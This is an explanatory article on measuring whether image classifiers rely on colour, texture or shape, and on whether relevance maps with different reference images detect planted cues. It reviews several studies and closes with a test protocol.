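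Someone who claims that a reference represents absence should say what is absent and show that the classifier treats the reference that way. For colour, this means showing the reference, reporting its score, and checking that other ways of removing colour give similar results. A low score alone is not enough, as the blurred orange showed.

Anyone who treats the reference as part of the question has to state that question alongside the map and draw conclusions only about it. Higgs and colleagues want researchers to choose a reference that fits the scientific question and report it with every attribution. Sarpong and Commey's checklist also includes the exact output explained and the known failures that may apply. If the two-pixel picture were the tomato photograph, an accurate caption for the blurred-reference map would state that the photograph scores 3.4 and its blurred copy 1.6, that the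 map explains the 1.8 difference, and that the blurred copy keeps the colour.

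## Testing reliance on colour and texture without a relevance map

A researcher can tell from a classifier's outputs whether it uses colour, without making a relevance map. One way is to remove the colour from every picture in a test set and count how many the classifier still gets right, which extends the four-image comparison from one photograph to thousands. Another is to train a classifier that can only succeed by using a known cue. A correct map of that classifier must show the cue, so the researcher can then see which references hide it.

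### Taking the colour out of a test set

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, borrowed their design from psychology experiments in which people name objects in normal colours, in grey and in wrong colours. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on three versions of the same pictures:

- the original
- a greyscale copy with the brightness $0.29\,r + 0.587\,g + 0.114\,b$ in all three channels
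- a copy in wrong colours, with the green values in the red channel, the blue values in the green channel and the red values in the blue channel, which turns a red strawberry blue

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. In the last three columns, the network started from weights learned on ImageNet.

| Pictures (classes) | Original | Grey | Wrong colours | Original, pretrained | Grey, pretrained | Wrong colours, pretrained |
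|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (200) | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Flowers (102) | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Cat and dog breeds (37) | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 59.1 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 61.4 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| STL-10 (10) | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

Without pretraining, the network recognised 92% of the flowers in colour but only 17% in grey. On STL-10, whose ten classes are as different as ships and cats, its accuracy fell by only six percentage points in grey. Three other architectures gave similar results, and Singh and colleagues conclude that reliance on colour depends more on the task than on the architecture. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced this reliance.

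Wrong colours reduced performance more than grey did in every row, which suggests that they acted as evidence for other classes. However, swapping the channels also changes the brightness. Pure yellow becomes magenta, and its brightness falls from 0.88 to 0.40, so some of the extra loss may come from altered patterns of light and dark.

### Cue conflict and its critics

The best-known test of texture against shape comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first removed cues from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds. Four ImageNet networks recognised greyscale copies about as well as the originals but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may have needed texture, but they may also have done worse because, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged, silhouettes and drawings look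 unlike any photograph the networks had trained on.

They therefore made pictures in which the two cues contradict each other. Style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, gave them 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified that picture as an Indian elephant. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

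$$\text{shape share} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The shape share was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For years, researchers widely cited this as evidence that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture.

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the design. The repainted "texture" includes colours and pieces of outline from its source picture. It covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

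*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026; a separate paper from the one on Spectral Integrated Gradients) adds that the score does not show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has the same shape share as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When ImageNet networks could choose among all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in only 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. About three quarters of their answers matched neither.

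People struggled with these images too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to name the shape or the texture, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much they agreed. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 source images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. The test pictures show one cue at a time, and the score depends on the rank $r_i$ that the network gives the correct class among all 1,000:

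$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A model scores 0.5 for ranking the correct class second and 0.01 for ranking it hundredth. Dividing the sensitivity to texture by the sum of both sensitivities gives ResNet-50 a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test.

The nearly even result is partly due to the design, because Kim and colleagues chose classes and pictures with cues that networks can easily recognise. It shows that ResNet-50 can use shape when shape is the only cue, but not how much it relies on shape in an ordinary photograph. Neither benchmark scores colour separately.

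### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues do not set cues against each other. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and made four edited versions of each:

- **Global shape:** they cut the picture into 3 by 3 tiles and shuffled them.
- **Local shape:** they did the same with 6 by 6 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels only if their colours are similar. It smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
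- **Colour:** they converted the picture to greyscale.

The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained after each edit.

| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
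| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the difference between them shows that training matters a great deal.

The evidence that texture matters little is weaker, because the edits differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling 6 by 6 tiles left only 15% to 20% of the edge structure. Removing half of a cue will usually reduce accuracy less than removing almost all of it.

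The choice of photographs may also have made the losses smaller. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so they could lose some evidence before the answer changed. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the smoothed pictures kept an average of 62% of the accuracy instead of 80%, although telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder. The order of the cues was more consistent than the percentages. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, and texture mattered more than colour in 78%.

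Among networks trained on other kinds of pictures, those for medical images depended more on colour, as one might expect from the MC-RISE results on traffic signs, and those for aerial photographs depended heavily on texture. For photographs of everyday subjects, including the flowers that Singh and colleagues used, Burgert and colleagues describe the effect of greyscale on pretrained networks as minor. But Singh and colleagues' pretrained network lost a third of its accuracy on the flowers when the pictures were turned grey. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so reliance on colour has to be measured for each trained network, even on the same collection of pictures.

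### What an edit changes besides the cue

A greyscale copy stands for "no colour" much as a reference image stands for "nothing there", and it has similar weaknesses. An edit meant to remove a cue can leave part of it in the picture, damage other cues, or add something new. Several controls help with these problems.

Testing an edit at several strengths shows whether accuracy falls gradually or only once the edit begins to damage features it wasn't meant to remove. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture and 66% of the edge structure, while the bilateral filter left 52% and 80%. If accuracy drops only under the blur, the lost edge structure could be the reason.

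Shuffling the tiles of a picture adds straight borders between them. To measure the effect of the borders alone, Burgert and colleagues copied them, two pixels wide, from the shuffled picture onto the original. The table gives the share of accuracy that remained with an 8 by 8 grid.

| Network | Borders only | Shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
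| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The borders alone caused about half of the loss for ResNet-50 with basic training and about a seventh for ConvNeXtV2. The borders also interrupt some real outlines, so these figures somewhat overstate the effect of the grid itself. Without this control, one would overestimate how much ResNet-50 depends on shape.

Removing the same cue in two different ways also helps. Exchanging the colour channels gave results similar to greyscale for most data sets, but accuracy on pictures of skin lesions fell further with exchanged channels. Removing two cues at once guards against cues that can replace each other. Pretrained networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

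Retraining on edited pictures shows whether they still contain enough information for the task. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on the original pictures had the correct class among its top five answers for 16.4% of the repainted ones, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures. The repainted pictures were therefore still recognisable, and the first network failed because of what it had learned. Retraining does not show whether it failed because it relied on the original textures or because its training pictures had no brushstrokes.

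Singh and colleagues retrained their network on images with randomly swapped colour channels, then on the original colours. Its accuracy on birds in wrong colours rose from 17.6% to 69.9%, but its accuracy on greyscale birds rose only from 31.0% to 45.4%. Swapping channels can turn a red wing blue, but it preserves much of the wing's contrast with a black body, whereas converting to greyscale can remove most of it. The greyscale pictures were also still unfamiliar to the network. Training another network on greyscale birds would show how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

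Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Colour may raise the score of a class that would rank first without it, so removing colour doesn't change the answer. Gains on some pictures can also cancel losses on others. Comparing each picture's raw class scores with and without colour reveals both effects.

### Classifiers with a planted cue

None of these tests provides a correct map for comparison. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* does so by training networks on pictures in which only a planted cue is useful. Zhou, Booth and colleagues proceeded as follows:

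1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Give each photograph a positive or negative label at random, so that the bird no longer reveals the label.
3. Edit part of every photograph with a positive label and leave the others unchanged.
4. Train a ResNet-34 from scratch to predict the labels.

When the labels are random, a network that ignores the edit gets only half of them right on average. If each label instead keeps its original value with probability $r$, the network's expected accuracy is at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Of 100 networks trained with random labels, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, so they must have used the planted cue.

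The random labels are necessary because a network may ignore a cue that is available to it. An earlier benchmark had paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and assumed that a correct map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it did well with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so nobody could say which pixels a correct map should highlight.

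They planted five cues: a blur around the edges of the picture, a darker centre, a vertical stripe with shifted hue, a stripe with random pixels, and a watermark. Each changes only a known region. Since the absence of the edit reveals the negative label, that region also matters in the unedited pictures. The score is the region's share of all credit, regardless of sign:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

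where $s_i$ is the score of input $i$ and $F$ is the region. For a nearly perfect network, this share should be close to 100%.

No method reached that consistently. The best was SHAP, which gave an average of 69% of the credit to regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have given them 40%. Part of the shortfall may be noise, because even tiny scores outside the region count against a map. If the average score outside is 0.3 times the average inside, the region gets

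$$\frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 69\%$$

The maps usually showed a watermark better when it was present than when the network relied on its absence. For most cues, the share of relevance assigned to the cue's region hardly rose as training made the network more dependent on the cue.

Of the five methods, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, which uses the activity of a late layer, need no reference image. SHAP used the whole test set as its references. LIME ran with its default settings, which fill each hidden segment with that segment's average colour. This barely changes the colour of a flat area, so it is a poor fill for detecting a planted hue. Zhou and colleagues did not compare grey, blurred and zero references, so their results do not show how much of the missing credit a different reference would have restored. They recommend a dry run, in which developers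 first train networks that must use a known feature and then check whether the planned method finds it.

### Digits with a coded corner

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) introduced Decoy MNIST, a dataset with a simpler planted cue. Each handwritten digit has a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a random corner. In the training pictures, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so it is white for a 0 and nearly black for a 9. In the test pictures, the shade is random.

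These squares show how each uniform reference hides a different digit's cue. The table gives the distance between the shade and each reference.

| Digit | Shade | Distance from black | Distance from mid-grey (127.5) | Distance from white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255 | 255 | 127.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 130 | 130 | 2.5 | 125 |
| 9 | 30 | 30 | 97.5 | 225 |

With a grey reference and equal gradients, the corner of a 5 gets 1/51 as much credit as the corner of a 0. A blurred reference would act much like a black one, because the background is black and a blur of $\sigma = 5$ leaves the centre of a square this small with only about 10% of its brightness.

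Giving the corner squares random shades in the test pictures shows how much a network depends on them. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses a variant with a square in all four corners. A network trained without the squares classified 98.7% of the digits correctly, and one trained with them 72.5%. The second network clearly relied on the squares, but it must also have used the digits, since guessing would give 10%. A map that assigns relevance to both could therefore be right. If the labels were random, only the squares would be useful, which would remove this uncertainty.

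Other versions add colour that reveals the label. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives the digits of each class their own colour. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), a coloured area that reveals the label fills half of the picture, next to the digit. A blurred reference should hide a large flat area like this. But both papers used the pictures to teach networks to ignore the colour, not to compare references.

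### What recent benchmarks plant

Decoy MNIST is still in use. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) includes it and a similar set made from pictures of skin lesions. Other recent benchmarks mostly add shapes to images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses Tetris-like blocks on noisy backgrounds and artificial lesions in brain scans. Blocks and lesions can test whether a map finds the right place, but they do not test reliance on a broad area of colour or a texture.

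Texture may be particularly difficult for heatmaps. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for heatmaps of networks that detect AI-generated pictures. It notes that the evidence in this task is a texture statistic spread over the picture rather than a compact object, and limits its conclusion to this task.

Planted cues can also make maps look better than they are. *Feature salience* warns that artificial lesions and other conspicuous structures may inflate scores, because a map that highlights whatever stands out will find them. *XAI-Units* argues that the known answers in synthetic data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly criticises benchmarks for tabular data that define the correct answer without looking at the model. Random labels largely answer this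 objection for trained networks, if one also changes the cue in individual pictures and checks that the output changes.

### A protocol for testing references

The following test uses photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and integrated gradients. The output to explain is $f = S_A - S_B$, the difference between the raw scores of labels A and B.

1. Take several thousand photographs and give each one label A or B by coin toss.
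2. Paint an evenly coloured disc with a radius of 30 pixels in the same place in every photograph, red for A and green for B. The two colours should be equally bright. Because every photograph has a disc, neither its presence nor its outline reveals the label.
3. Train a network on most of the photographs and test it on the rest. An accuracy above 95% shows that it uses the colour of the disc, since ignoring the disc would give about 50%.
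4. Confirm this for individual test photographs by exchanging red and green, which should reverse the answer. Then exchange the colour only within 10 pixels of the centre, with a soft transition, and record how much $f$ changes. The network might use only the colour at the rim, in which case a map is right to leave the middle blank.
5. Compute maps with a mid-grey reference, a blurred copy ($\sigma = 10$), an array of zeros and a black image. Check the actual colour of the zeros, which nearly duplicate the grey reference after ImageNet rescaling.
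6. Add a map whose reference is the same photograph with the other disc colour. All pixels outside the disc match this reference, so the disc must receive all the credit. If it doesn't, there is an error in the software.
7. For each map, record $f(x)$, $f(x')$, and the share of credit in the whole disc and in its middle. The disc covers 5.6% of the picture and its middle 0.6%. Train a control network on the same pictures to recognise their original subjects, with disc colours assigned at random. Count a cue as missed if its region gets no more than its share of the area, or no more than it gets in maps of the control network.
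8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with a mid-grey disc for A and a black disc for B.
9. Repeat them with a texture. Fill the disc with stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, horizontal for A and vertical for B, in the same two shades of grey. In step 4, smooth the disc as well, which should reduce the accuracy to about 50%.
10. Train several networks for each cue from different starting weights, to check that the results do not depend on one of them.

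The distances in the integrated gradients formula lead to these expectations:

| Planted cue | Mid-grey reference | Blurred copy | Black reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green disc | Visible | Rim visible, middle missed | Visible |
| Grey or black disc | Grey disc missed | Rim visible, middle missed | Black disc missed |
| Striped disc | Visible | Visible | Visible, dark stripes fainter |

With $\sigma = 10$, pixels within 10 pixels of the disc's centre keep at most about 4% of their contrast with the surroundings.

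Comparing the effect of recolouring with the relevance maps for the same network and photograph can reveal a reference artefact. Suppose that recolouring the middle of the red disc lowers $f$ from 5 to 1, and that the map with the grey reference marks the middle but the map with the blurred reference leaves it blank. The network does depend on the colour there, and the map with the blurred reference misses this because of the choice of reference. If recolouring the middle barely changes $f$, the map with the blurred reference is right, and the network uses the rim.

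The grey reference could also miss the green disc if the network has learned to output B whenever a picture contains no red. It could then give the same output for a plain grey picture as for a photograph with a green disc, so $f(x) = f(x')$ and the credits would add up to zero. In that case, using the reference with a red disc from step 6 restores the missing credit.
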